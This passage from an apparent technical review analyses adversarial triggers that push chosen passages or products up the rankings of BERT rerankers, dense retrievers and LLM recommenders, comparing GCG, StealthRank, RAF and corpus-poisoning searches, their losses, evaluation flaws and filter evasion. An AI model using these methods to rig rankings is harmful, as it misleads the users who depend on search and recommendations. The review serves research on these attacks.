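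Pasting in the query moved 86.9% of passages that started between ranks 51 and 100 into the top 10, compared with 81.3% for the token search with the best stand-in. *EMPRA* (2024), a paper on attacks that insert whole sentences, gives the same percentages for the token search with all three stand-ins. It probably reused these results, so it doesn't count as a second replication.

Pasting the query into the text can't serve as a baseline for a universal trigger, because there is no single query to paste. Wang and colleagues used random tokens, which are easy to beat. A fixed phrase that makes any text look like a good answer would be a stronger baseline, as would the most frequent tokens from per-query searches. The only such comparison in their paper is the frequency count for demotion.

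Wang and colleagues promoted only documents from the lower half of a list of 100, so they didn't test how well universal triggers promote documents ranked further down. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the per-query search with the best stand-in moved 81.3% of passages from ranks 51–100 into the top 10, but only 61.5% of those at the bottom of 1,000. With the stand-in trained on 200 queries, the figures were 33.2% and 9.0%. A universal trigger can't add the words that would connect a passage to the query, so its success rate may drop even more for passages that start out irrelevant.

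### Newer cross-encoders

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested universal triggers on a newer cross-encoder. Researchers still use Wang and colleagues' method as a baseline, but only in its per-query form.

In the most recent comparison, Bigdeli and colleagues tested the triggers on MiniLM and two other cross-encoders, built on the language models ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa. The passages came from the bottom of MiniLM's list of 1,000, and the triggers added about 11 tokens on average. The table gives the results for the 200 queries of TREC-DL 2019.

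| Cross-encoder | Passages that rose | Reached top 10 | Reached top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 99.9% | 16.1% | 47.6% |
| ELECTRA | 97.2% | 19.7% | 46.7% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 97.5% | 16.5% | 42.9% |

The triggers worked about equally well on all three models, so what they exploit is not specific to one model. The success rates are much lower than the best rates in Chen and colleagues' tests, but close to those with the Natural Questions stand-in. The drop is therefore more likely due to the quality of the stand-in than to any improvement in the rankers.

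On ordinary MS MARCO queries, only 4.2% of the passages reached MiniLM's top 10. Part of this difference comes from the choice of queries, because the test set contained an unusually high share of difficult ones. Bigdeli and colleagues had trained on most of the queries where their own attack did well. Of the 200 left for testing, 125 were queries where it had not produced large enough gains.

Karmakar and colleagues' single-word insertion attack worked less well on monoT5, a reranker built on the language model T5, than on BERT. When they used gradients to choose where to insert the word, 91% of documents rose in rank on BERT but only 65% on monoT5. The synonym-replacement method PRADA, which they ran with full access to each model, raised 97% of documents on BERT and 70% on monoT5. Both attacks used monoT5's own gradients, so the drop can't be due to a poor stand-in model. A universal trigger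 found on BERT might lose as much effectiveness on monoT5 or more, and only a new search on monoT5 itself would show how vulnerable that model is.

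## What changes when a language model ranks the whole list at once?

A listwise LLM reranker writes its ranking as text, so a trigger usually has no relevance score to raise. Instead, the search looks for tokens that make the model more likely to give a chosen answer, typically one that starts with the target's name. Most experiments use product recommendations, and each trigger targets a single product. When researchers shuffled the lists, triggers from plain GCG had roughly no effect, while the best method moved products up about two places in a list of ten.

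### Making a chosen answer more likely

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The finished ranking has no useful gradient, but these probabilities do. Let $X$ be the prompt with the trigger in place and $z_1, \dots, z_m$ the tokens of the wanted answer. The loss is the cross-entropy of that answer:

$$L = -\log p(z \mid X) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(z_t \mid X, z_{<t}).$$

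The program can compute this without generating a ranking. It appends the desired answer to the prompt, runs the model once, and reads off the probability of each answer token. A backward pass then gives the gradient at each trigger token, and the HotFlip scores and exact tests work as before.

Most of the loss tends to come from the token that determines which product the model names. If a name has three tokens with probabilities 0.05, 0.90 and 0.95, the tokens add 3.00, 0.11 and 0.05 to the loss.

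This loss concerns only first place. A trigger that raises the probability of the wanted answer from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3, but it may not change the product's rank. Another trigger might lift the product from tenth to second and hardly change the loss.

Some listwise rerankers do produce scores. FIRST, a model described in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, scores each passage by the logit of its identifier (the raw number behind the token's probability) at the moment when the model is about to write its first identifier. Let $s$ be the target's logit and $a_j$ the logit of competitor $j$. If we ignore tokens that aren't identifiers, the cross-entropy of the target's identifier is the ListNet loss, $-\log P$. Because the trigger can also change the competitors' logits, the gradient has a second part, as it did for the pairwise loss:

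$$\nabla L = -(1-P)\,\nabla s + \sum_j P_j\,\nabla a_j,$$

where $P_j$ is the probability that competitor $j$ comes first. Lowering the current leader's logit helps most, because the leader has the largest $P_j$.

How a trigger can affect competing products depends on its position in the list. Most of these models process text from left to right, so a token affects only what comes after it. A trigger in the third product's description can change how the model represents products four to ten, but not the first two. If the target product is last, its trigger can influence only the end of the prompt and the answer. A search that always puts the target last therefore gives no information about how the trigger affects products that follow it.

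### Ten coffee machines

Kumar and Lakkaraju gave Llama 2 a list of ten invented coffee machines and asked for an affordable one. Their two targets were ColdBrew Master, which cost $199 and almost never appeared in the recommendations, and QuickBrew Express, which cost $89 and usually came second. They started with a row of asterisks as the trigger and ran GCG for 2,000 iterations to make the model answer "1." followed by the target's name.

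With the products in a fixed order, ColdBrew Master reached first place within 100 iterations and QuickBrew Express within 1,000. In the example response that Kumar and Lakkaraju print, the model gives a greeting and then lists ColdBrew Master first, so the trigger worked even though the response didn't begin with the target answer.

The triggers were much weaker when the product order changed. In 200 tests with shuffled products, ColdBrew Master's trigger improved its rank about 40% of the time and made no difference about 60% of the time. The model rarely recommended this machine without the trigger, so "no difference" probably means that it stayed off the list. QuickBrew Express's trigger, described earlier, hurt its rank about as often as it helped.

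Shuffling the products at every iteration makes the search minimise an average over orders:

$$\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[-\log p(z \mid X_{\pi}(x))\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the order of the products and $x$ is the trigger. With this change, each trigger rarely did harm. But the experiment was small, with two products, one request and one model, and it used the same competitors in the search and the tests.

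### Order matters even without a trigger

Several experiments from 2026 measured how much a ranking depends on the order of the input. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) gave three open models lists of 25 films or books, each in 20 different orders. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Average tau ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, so shuffling the input reversed 15% to 21% of the pairs in the output on average.

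Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, used the order of the list as an attack. They left every description unchanged, tried 50 random orders for each target, and kept the one in which the model ranked the target highest. With a film recommender built on Llama 3.2 3B, this moved 12% of the targets from outside the top five to inside it, compared with 2.3% for a single random order. For books, trying 50 orders moved between 43% and 57% of the targets into the top five across eight models. Five different instructions to ignore the order made no real difference.

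They also found that moving a film to a favourable position in the input list raised its rank by 1.86 places on average, while adding the user's favourite genre to its description raised it by 0.33. An optimised trigger might do better than this edit, but the effect of position can easily be as large as the effect a trigger test is meant to measure.

The position a model favours in the list varies. In Bito and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.2 3B favoured items late in the list without extra training, but items a little before the middle after Zhang and colleagues had trained it to rank films. Passage rerankers in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* did best when the relevant passage came near the start. Training, or the way researchers read scores from the model, seems to affect the favoured position as much as the underlying model does.

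A language model can rank a whole list without depending on the order of the candidates. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) describes a reranker that does this by restricting attention between candidates and giving them all the same position numbers. When Zhang and colleagues tested a model of this kind on films, reordering the candidates moved none of the targets into the top five.

### Two searches for readable triggers

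GCG triggers usually look like gibberish, and two later methods are meant to make them readable. *StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) optimises soft words, the weighted mixtures of tokens described earlier. Its loss sums the cross-entropy of the wanted answer, a measure of fluency, and a penalty for words such as "top" and "recommend". Each update takes a gradient step and adds random noise, which can help the search leave a poor solution. After 2,000 updates, the program converts the mixtures into real tokens.

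This last step can undo the gains. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a StealthRank text for a novel that put the book first after 299 updates but ninth after 999, even though the loss on the soft words had continued to fall.

Their own method, Rank Anything First (RAF), works with real tokens and writes the trigger from left to right at the end of the product description. At each position, it searches in two stages:

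1. It combines the gradient of the ranking loss with each token's probability as the next word, and keeps the best 512 tokens.
2. It computes the exact ranking and readability losses for these tokens, combines the two, and draws a token at random, favouring those with a low combined loss.

The program repeats both stages until the choice settles, then moves to the next position. The ranking loss is the average cross-entropy per token of the wanted answer. The readability loss is the negative log-probability of the candidate token, given the description and the trigger so far. In the second stage, its weight is

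$$w_{\text{read}} = \beta\,\frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant, $H$ is the entropy of the model's next-word prediction and $H_{\max}$ is the highest value it could have. Entropy is low when the model is confident about the next word. Readability therefore counts most where the text strongly suggests a particular word, and the ranking loss has more influence where many words would fit.

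When the model was very confident, this weighting sometimes led RAF to produce a natural continuation of the description that did not improve the product's rank.

### What happened when the lists were shuffled

Xing and colleagues compared the three methods, each with 30-token triggers, on lists of ten books, ten cameras and ten coffee machines. They shuffled the list for every run and used ten random seeds. The table gives the target's mean rank, where 1 is best.

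| List | Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | DeepSeek 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | RAF | 4.43 | 4.20 | 5.33 | 4.13 |
| Books | StealthRank | 6.68 | 6.88 | 5.90 | 4.70 |
| Books | GCG | 6.70 | 5.85 | 6.09 | 6.30 |
| Cameras | RAF | 3.37 | 2.54 | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| Cameras | StealthRank | 5.20 | 4.37 | 6.10 | 4.96 |
| Cameras | GCG | 6.83 | 5.61 | 6.52 | 6.91 |
| Coffee machines | RAF | 3.26 | 2.79 | 2.36 | 3.57 |
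| Coffee machines | StealthRank | 7.34 | 5.54 | 5.87 | 4.34 |
| Coffee machines | GCG | 5.85 | 5.59 | 6.52 | 6.04 |

If each product takes a turn as the target and the model lists all ten, the mean rank without a trigger must be 5.5. RAF did better than 5.5 in all twelve tests, StealthRank in five and GCG in none.

However, the 5.5 is calculated, not measured. Some products in Xing and colleagues' examples have rank 11, which must mean that the model left them out. If a model listed six products and omitted four, the mean rank would be 6.5 without any trigger, so a GCG result of 6.5 wouldn't show that the trigger did harm.

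The closest thing to a control is a version of RAF that optimised only readability. Its mean rank on Llama 3.1 across the three lists was 5.81, compared with 6.46 for GCG, so the GCG triggers did no better than fluent text that wasn't optimised for ranking.

Xing and colleagues ran the GCG baseline themselves, and their settings could have greatly affected its results. When Tang and colleagues ran GCG for comparison, they tested only 20 swaps per iteration from a pool of 7,680. A similar setting here would have made GCG look weaker than it is. But GCG also had almost no effect when Nimase and colleagues compared each product with and without its trigger in the same ten orders. The Xing and Nimase results aren't fully independent, because Xiyang Hu co-wrote both papers and the StealthRank paper.

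### Why did earlier results look better?

Tang and colleagues had reported far better ranks for StealthRank and GCG on the same three product categories with Llama 3.1.

| Method and list | Tang and colleagues | Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| StealthRank, books | 1.6 | 6.68 |
| StealthRank, cameras | 1.0 | 5.20 |
| StealthRank, coffee machines | 1.8 | 7.34 |
| GCG, books | 4.4 | 6.70 |
| GCG, cameras | 2.7 | 6.83 |
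| GCG, coffee machines | 3.6 | 5.85 |

Xing and colleagues say that the earlier evaluations always placed the target last in the input list. This could make a trigger look more effective than it is, for two reasons. The search can adapt to the exact order used in the test, as it did with the coffee machines. The target may also start with an unusually bad rank. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that four commercial models mostly kept products in the order they were given, so the last product had almost no chance of reaching the top five. If a trigger only made such a model rank at random, the last of ten products would rise from tenth place to 5.5 on average, but in a shuffled test the same trigger would appear to have no effect.

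Fixed order may not be the whole explanation, because the earlier papers describe their tests differently. Tang and colleagues say they put the target last during the search but at a random position during evaluation. Kumar and Lakkaraju show a prompt with the target in third place, but also report results for shuffled lists.

The rest of the prompt also matters. Nimase and colleagues rescored finished StealthRank texts on the same model with a new evaluation script. On these three categories, the average gain fell from 43% to 3% of the distance between last place and first. The new script changed the chat format, the product format and the wording of the request, and took the median over ten orderings, but they didn't test these changes separately. StealthRank texts can be fragile, since in two of Tang and colleagues' examples, changing one token took a product from first place to not being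 mentioned.

RAF's advantage also shrank in the new evaluation. On Llama 3.1, RAF had averaged a rank of 3.69, a gain of about 20% compared with the expected 5.5. Nimase and colleagues measured a gain of 2% on the same categories. The change of prompt can't fully explain the drop, because a search that tried out its texts on the test prompt gained only 5% on these lists.

### Does readable text work better?

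When Xing and colleagues removed the readability loss from RAF, the mean rank on Llama 3.1 worsened from 3.69 to 5.01. This is surprising, because a search that optimizes only for rank should do at least as well on rank as one that also optimizes for readability. The ranking-only search took several times as long to settle, and its shortlists changed a lot from one step to the next. The readability loss may therefore help by steadying the search, rather than because the model prefers fluent text.

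Some evidence suggests that the content of the text matters too. Xing and colleagues made RAF triggers for cameras on Llama 3.1, where the mean rank was 3.37, and tested them on other models. The mean rank was 3.49 on Mistral, 3.92 on DeepSeek and 3.32 on Vicuna. The Vicuna result was better than the 4.03 from triggers made on Vicuna itself, so these triggers can't depend only on quirks of Llama 3.1.

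Nimase and colleagues also asked a language model to rewrite product descriptions in particular styles, for example by adding quotations or statistics, without giving it access to the ranker. The six best styles gained between 7.9% and 12.5%, well above the gain from any of the three gradient methods.

RAF's triggers did not transfer to GPT-5.1, a much stronger model. Target items had a mean rank of 5.76 with RAF's triggers, close to the 5.5 expected with no trigger, and 5.95 with StealthRank's.

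### How close are these triggers to being universal?

Kumar and Lakkaraju's triggers, StealthRank's and RAF's are all made for single items. A universal search would have to average over queries, lists and targets as well as orders:

$$\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_{(q,\,C,\,d,\,\pi)}\big[-\log p(z_d \mid X)\big],$$

where $q$ is the query, $C$ the list of candidates, $d$ the target and $z_d$ an answer that puts $d$ first. The wanted answer would be a camera's name in one example and a novel's in the next, but the program could still average the gradients. None of the three methods does this.

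The nearest evidence comes from RAF. Xing and colleagues found that its searches for different products, such as an espresso machine and a cappuccino maker, could produce nearly the same phrases, including "stainless steel body" and "user-friendly interface". They considered this a weakness because a website could easily detect the repetition. It also suggests that the ranking gradient leads the search to some of the same words for different products, much as the per-query searches on BERT repeatedly produced "acceptable".

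The evidence is thin, though, because both examples are coffee machines, for which these phrases are natural selling points, and the paper doesn't say how often the searches converged. A direct test would be to add one product's trigger to other products, first within a category and then from coffee machines to books.

General persuasion techniques work across many kinds of product. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* tested 19 techniques from advertising and communication research on seven models, including GPT-5.4, in ten product areas. The strongest technique put the chosen product first in 76% of cases. But unlike a universal trigger, which has to use the same tokens every time, a technique can use different words for each product.

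## How do trigger length, starting tokens and position affect success?

Longer triggers usually work better, although the first few tokens account for most of the effect. The tokens a search starts from make little difference on average, but the results of some searches vary widely between runs. On BERT rerankers, triggers usually work best at the start of the document, while position seems to matter much less on dense retrievers. Most of the evidence on rerankers concerns per-query triggers.

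### How many tokens does a trigger need?

The clearest figures for universal triggers come from a sentiment classifier, not a ranker. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on one set of film reviews and tested them on another. One word at the front of positive reviews cut the classifier's accuracy from 86.2% to 46%. Three words cut it to 29.1%, and ten words to 13%. The first word removed 40 percentage points, the next two about eight each on average, and the last seven just over two each.

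On some tasks, a single word works so well that a second could add almost nothing. The same team attacked models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. When it did follow, adding one word cut accuracy from about 90% to below 2%. When the sentences contradicted each other, the best single words cut accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average, depending on the model. Most of the strongest words were closely linked to a particular answer in the training data, as "nobody" was to contradiction.

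For rankers, Wang and colleagues varied the number of tokens at the start of ClueWeb09 documents from one to 20. Seven tokens moved documents more than 90% of the possible distance, and 20 moved them almost all the way. The gains became small after five. For a single token, the paper gives a shift of 46 without a unit. The surrounding figures are percentages, so this probably means 46% of the possible distance, or about 35 places for a document at rank 25.

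The paper doesn't say whether this curve describes per-query or universal triggers, but per-query is much more likely. Promotion and demotion gave about equal shifts along the curve. At five tokens, this pattern fits the per-query results (81% and 86%) but not the universal ones (63% and 84%). A universal promotion trigger would also have had to jump from 63% at five tokens to above 90% at seven, a range where the gains were shrinking.

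The curve flattens partly because the measure has a maximum. A document that has already moved 85% of the way can gain at most another 15 percentage points, however good the extra tokens are. A universal promotion trigger has more room to improve at five tokens, so its curve may well flatten later.

In two studies of dense retrievers, longer triggers generally worked better across many queries. Su and colleagues built adversarial passages of 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 tokens and found that, once the search had converged, the longer ones generally reached the top 20 for more queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif, whose triggers each target queries on one topic, found that similarity to the target queries rose up to about 200 tokens and then levelled off.

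Xing and colleagues tested RAF, which makes a trigger for a single product, at different trigger lengths on language-model rerankers. Longer triggers generally did better on Llama 3.1, and ten tokens of RAF beat 30 tokens of GCG or StealthRank. Beating those two methods shows little, because neither one's average on this model was better than the rank expected with no trigger. Fluent text generated without the ranking loss had no benefit, so length alone didn't help.

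### What do the extra tokens cost?

Every added position multiplies the number of possible triggers by the size of the vocabulary, so usually at least one of them comes closer to the target. A longer trigger isn't guaranteed to get closer, because the vocabulary has no blank token and even a filler word changes the score. But a search can often find a nearly harmless filler, so a longer trigger should rarely do much worse than a shorter one if the search is thorough.

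Longer triggers are harder to search for because they have more positions to fill. In their comparison of lengths, Su and colleagues allowed 100 exact tests per step whatever the length. AGGD divides these tests equally among the positions, so each position in a longer trigger gets fewer tests.

| Tokens in the passage | Possible passages | Tokens tested at each position per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 10²² | 20 |
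| 10 | about 10⁴⁵ | 10 |
| 25 | about 10¹¹² | 4 |
| 50 | about 10²²⁴ | 2 |
| 100 | about 10⁴⁴⁸ | 1 |

With a 100-token trigger, the program tests only the token ranked highest by the gradient at each position, which is often not the best one. It can still succeed because 100 positions give it many chances to find a swap that helps.

Random-position HotFlip always tests a full shortlist, but it visits each position less often as the trigger gets longer. In 5,000 steps, it visits each position of a five-token trigger about 1,000 times and each position of a 100-token trigger about 50 times. GASLITE's usual settings allow 2,000 visits in total, which is 20 per position for 100 tokens and ten for 200. Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the other settings fixed when they varied the length, and they note that different settings might suit longer triggers better. The levelling-off at 200 tokens may therefore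 be due to too few visits per position rather than a limit on what longer triggers can do.

*DeRAG* (2025) found a related trade-off for per-query suffixes on dense retrievers. One version of its gradient-free evolutionary search produced shorter suffixes but took more iterations than a fixed-length version. A gradient-based method converged fastest but always used the full five tokens. The tests used collections of only 1,000 documents, where reaching the top is fairly easy.

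Longer triggers are also easier to notice. According to Li and colleagues, the average MS MARCO passage has 56 words. A six-word trigger adds about a tenth to that, while a 100-token trigger probably more than doubles it. Ben-Tov and Sharif capped triggers at 100 tokens, the longest that kept their passages within the normal range of lengths. They also tested ten-token triggers against a filter that removes improbable text. These triggers kept most of their success, probably because a few odd tokens have less effect on the average probability of the whole passage.

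### Does it matter where the search starts?

Wallace and colleagues start the search from repeated copies of the word "the", and Wang and colleagues start from a row of BERT's mask tokens. Li and colleagues, like Zhong and colleagues before them, start from a random passage in the collection.

In theory, the best place to start would be the token closest to the average of all the embeddings, because the HotFlip score's error grows with the squared distance to the new token. If $\bar{e}$ is the average embedding, the mean squared distance from a starting embedding $e$ to the tokens of the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ is

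$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \lVert v - e\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \lVert v - \bar{e}\rVert^2 + \lVert e - \bar{e}\rVert^2.$$

The first term on the right is the same for every starting token, so the token nearest the average has the smallest total. Wallace and colleagues tried this token and got about the same results as with "the". The advantage would last only until the first replacement at each position, which moves the search away from the centre.

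Ben-Tov and Sharif compared five starting texts for GASLITE. The table shows the share of unseen queries on the target topic for which the passage reached the top ten, averaged over three topics with three runs each.

| Starting text | Reached top ten |
|---|---|
| Text that GPT-2 wrote to continue the passage | 54.8% |
| An exclamation mark, repeated | 58.4% |
| Random passages from the collection | 56.3% |
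| Passages that answer the target queries | 54.0% |
| The target queries themselves | 55.5% |

Starting from a repeated exclamation mark worked best, though by a small margin. Starting from the queries or their answers didn't help, even though it should put the search much closer to its goal. After 100 rounds, little of the starting text's advantage seems to remain.

Some of these differences must be chance. GASLITE's default combination, GPT-2 text with the trigger at the end, seems to appear twice in the published results, scoring 54.8% in this comparison and 52.6% in a comparison of positions.

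The starting text had no clear effect on fluency either. The final passages had almost the same perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, whether the search started from GPT-2's sentences or from exclamation marks. Ben-Tov and Sharif, however, say their triggers look more natural than those of Zhong and colleagues, partly because GASLITE starts from natural text.

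### Why do some runs fail when the average is good?

A search's success can depend heavily on chance even when no starting text is consistently better than the others. Li and colleagues ran the original HotFlip code by Zhong and colleagues and their own faster version with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Each run built one 50-token passage. The table shows the average share of test queries for which the passage ranked in the top 20, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

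| Retriever and dataset | Original code | Faster code |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Natural Questions | 80.1% (2.7) | 73.1% (19.9) |
| Contriever-MS, Natural Questions | 48.4% (1.3) | 44.6% (21.2) |
| Contriever, MS MARCO | 62.3% (5.0) | 56.3% (13.4) |
| Contriever-MS, MS MARCO | 9.8% (2.7) | 8.8% (5.8) |

Li and colleagues attribute the variation in results partly to the random starting passages. These can't be the whole explanation, because the original code also starts from random passages and its results varied much less. A poor start probably hurts the final result only when the rest of the search fails to correct it.

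AGGD gives similar evidence. Su and colleagues describe its search path as deterministic, so the outcome should depend only on the starting passage and the queries in each batch. Yet its results on Contriever-MS and MS MARCO had a standard deviation of 17 points.

Wallace and colleagues found that random restarts all ended with similar losses. This is consistent with the figures above, partly because those are success rates, and runs with nearly equal losses can have quite different success rates. A small change in similarity can move a passage across the threshold for many queries at once. In GASLITE's ablation test, removing gradient averaging lowered the passage's similarity to its target only from 0.975 to 0.966, but that was enough to cut its success rate by 13 points.

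The searches also differed in when they stopped. Wallace and colleagues optimised a few tokens until the loss stopped improving, while Li and colleagues optimised 50 tokens for a fixed number of steps. In a separate test, Li and colleagues found that their single passages kept improving with more steps. A search that stops early keeps more of its starting text, whether or not that text helps.

Planting ten passages hides the effect of a bad start, because the other passages can make up for one that started badly. A universal trigger is a single sequence, so it has no other passages to compensate.

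Zhong and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.5% for a single passage on Contriever-MS and Natural Questions. Li and colleagues ran the same code and got 48.4%, with a standard deviation of only 1.3 points, so an unlucky seed is unlikely to explain the difference. They suspect a typing error in the original paper.

### What should a paper say about seeds?

At a minimum, a paper should give the number of runs, the average and the spread. Suppose researchers run two searches five times each, and each search has a standard deviation of 20 points. The difference between the averages then has a standard error of about 13 points, so a gap of less than about 25 points could easily be chance. If the standard deviation were 3 points, a gap of four points would be enough to take seriously.

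It should also say what the seed changes. The standard deviations of 16 to 19 points in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison of starting texts look as bad as the results in the table above, but they combine different seeds with different topics, and some topics are much harder to attack than others. When Ben-Tov and Sharif changed only the seed within one topic, the standard deviation was 1.9 points. Xing and colleagues used ten seeds that changed both RAF's random choices and the order of the products, so their averages don't show which of the two caused more variation.

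Papers should also make clear whether they report the average of several runs or the best one. The best of five runs is typically about one standard deviation above the average, which would add 20 points in the worst cases here. The average is fairer for comparing two search methods, but the best run may be a more realistic measure of the danger, because an attacker can run the search five times and publish only the best trigger. Researchers who report the best run must select it using different queries from those in the final test.

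Without such figures for Wang and colleagues' universal triggers, nobody can tell whether a second search on the same BERT ranker would have done equally well.

### Front, middle or end?

Wang and colleagues tested five tokens at six places in ClueWeb09 documents: the start, the middle, the end, random positions, and the positions where the gradient was largest and smallest. Placing the tokens at the start shifted ranks much more than placing them anywhere else. These were probably per-query triggers too.

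Wang and colleagues suggest that this result arises because BERT rankers give more weight to words near the beginning, but they leave this to future work. BERT's limit of 512 tokens doesn't explain the result. Many ClueWeb09 documents are longer than that, but Wang and colleagues cut them to the limit before adding triggers, so BERT still read the triggers placed at the end.

Another possible reason is that the five tokens are next to each other at the start of the document. At the positions with the largest or smallest gradients, they may be scattered, where they couldn't form a phrase. The test doesn't separate these two effects.

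In the single-word attack by Karmakar and colleagues, placing the word at the start of the document did much worse than using positions chosen with the help of gradients. The start could still be the best fixed position for documents in general, because their program tested several positions in each document and kept the best.

Liu and colleagues placed six-word per-query triggers at the front, middle and end of MS MARCO passages and tested them on MiniLM. The table shows the share of passages that reached the top 100. The paper's text describes this as the top 50, but the figures for the front match its top-100 results elsewhere.

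| Version of PAT | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 15.2% | 9.6% | 17.2% |
| Without the fluency term | 20.4% | 10.2% | 18.8% |
| Without the term for fitting the passage | 29.4% | 19.8% | 18.4% |
| Without either term | 33.4% | 26.6% | 24.0% |

The full version did about equally well at the front and the end, since a two-point difference could be chance with 500 passages. It did clearly worse in the middle.

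The other rows suggest why the front lost its usual advantage. PAT measures how well a trigger fits the passage by using a model to estimate how likely the trigger is to follow the passage, which favours text that would suit the end. Removing this term almost doubled the success rate at the front but hardly changed it at the end. Without either camouflage term, the front was best by seven points. Pasting in the query also worked best at the front. These results agree with those of Wang and colleagues for a search that aims only at rank.

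Wallace and colleagues moved finished universal triggers from the front of a paragraph to the end. The share of questions for which the model gave exactly the planted answer fell from 34.4% to 13.5% for "who" questions, from 39.4% to 13.9% for "when" and from 42.9% to 31.6% for "where". It rose from 31.6% to 37.4% for "why", but there were only 155 "why" questions, so this was an increase of nine successes.

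Moving a finished trigger is a harsh test because the search optimized its tokens for the original position. Ben-Tov and Sharif instead ran a new search for each position. Their passages reached the top ten for 55.2% of queries with the trigger at the front, 52.3% with it in the middle and 52.6% with it at the end. When the trigger made up the whole passage, the figure was 58.7%. The gaps between the three positions are about as large as the gap between the two apparent runs of the default settings. A new search may make up for a weaker position, but these triggers were also much longer and were tested on a different kind of model.

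### Why length and position need testing together

Position may have mattered so little for GASLITE because a 100-token trigger attached to one or two sentences makes up most of the passage wherever it is placed. That result is weak evidence about how position affects a five-token trigger in a 500-token document.

Testing trigger length and position separately can mislead, because the effect of each can depend on the other. Suppose each trigger token adds 1 to a document's score at the start and 0.5 at the end, and the document needs 3 more points to rank first. The trigger then needs three tokens at the start but six at the end. A researcher who tests only the start will conclude that triggers longer than three tokens bring no further benefit. One who compares positions using six tokens will conclude that position doesn't matter, while one who uses three will find that the trigger succeeds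 only at the start.

The data from all three studies could be correct, but each study tested position with only one trigger length. Wang and colleagues used five tokens, Liu and colleagues used six words, and Ben-Tov and Sharif used 100 tokens. Wang and colleagues also varied the length, but only with the trigger at the start.

In a long document, a trigger at the start pushes the same number of tokens at the end past BERT's limit, so part of the change in rank may come from the lost text. Twenty tokens are 4% of BERT's maximum input, and 100 are about a fifth. Adding the same number of neutral tokens instead would show how much of the change comes from losing text.

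A better experiment would run a new search for every combination of length and position, with the same seeds and the same number of visits to each token. It would have to test universal triggers on unseen queries, because a per-query trigger can contain the query's own words, which alone may reduce the number of tokens it needs.

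## Which queries should the trigger be optimised on?

The search fits the trigger to a training set of queries, but the trigger has to work on queries outside that set. A varied sample produces a trigger that works on a wider range of queries, while a narrow one produces a trigger that works better on fewer. Most of the evidence comes from dense retrievers. Of the five that researchers have attacked most often, only Contriever returned a single adversarial passage for most unseen queries in a full-size collection. On the others, an attacker needs many passages, each made for a group of similar queries.

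### How many queries does the search need?

A longer trigger can fit its sample more closely, so it needs a larger sample. Suppose we want to be 95% sure that the success rate on new queries from the same source is no more than five percentage points below the rate on the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the worst-case estimates for BERT rerankers, a five-token trigger then needs about 11,000 queries and a 50-token passage needs about 104,000. Natural Questions, with 132,803 training questions, and MS MARCO, with 532,761, are large enough even by this cautious standard, but the 200 ClueWeb09 queries that Wang and colleagues used are too few.

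Dense retrievers should need far fewer queries, because the search depends on them only through their average vector. Suppose that every query vector has length 1 and that two different queries have an average cosine similarity of $c$. The average of all possible query vectors then has length $\sqrt{c}$. Its cosine similarity to the average of $N$ sampled queries is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{c + (1-c)/N}}.$$

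The table gives this similarity for three made-up values of $c$.

| Queries | 10 sampled | 60 sampled | 1,000 sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One topic ($c = 0.5$) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mixed subjects ($c = 0.1$) | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Almost unrelated ($c = 0.02$) | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

Sixty queries are enough to find almost exactly the right direction for one topic. For unrelated queries, it takes a thousand or more, after which adding more of the same kind hardly changes the direction. In a single-topic experiment, *TROPT* (2026), which presents an open framework for token searches, fitted ten passages to 61 queries about Harry Potter. The attack succeeded for 72–76% of 62 new queries on two retrievers, in a collection of eight million passages.

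The search by Zhong and colleagues uses a batch of 64 queries at each step, so it draws 320,000 queries over 5,000 steps for a single passage. That is enough to use each Natural Questions query about 2.4 times, but it covers at most 60% of the MS MARCO queries.

Small batches can also give a misleading estimate of a swap's effect. Suppose a swap raises the average similarity, but its effect varies between queries with a standard deviation ten times the average gain. The swap will look harmful in about 21% of batches of 64 queries, but in fewer than 1% of batches of 640. On a dense retriever, larger batches require very little extra computation.

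### Breadth against strength

The similarity between queries also limits how well one passage can match them all. On a retriever that uses cosine similarity, a passage's average similarity to the queries cannot exceed $\sqrt{c}$, the length of their average vector. This limit is 1 for a single query, 0.71 when $c$ is 0.5, and 0.32 when $c$ is 0.1. Retrievers that use the plain dot product have no such limit, because they don't fix the length of a passage's vector.

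Suppose queries fall into two equally common topics. The average similarity is 0.5 between queries on the same topic and 0 between queries on different topics. A passage needs a similarity of 0.6 to a query to reach the top ten.

| Passage | Average similarity, topic 1 | Average similarity, topic 2 | Average over all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at both topics | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Aimed at topic 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.35 |

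The first passage scores higher on average similarity, the usual loss, but misses the top ten for a typical query on either topic. The second passage does poorly on half the queries but reaches the top ten for most of the rest. Two passages, one for each topic, would reach the top ten for most queries on both.

Ben-Tov and Sharif measured the trade-off on nine retrievers, with all 8.8 million MS MARCO passages in the collection.

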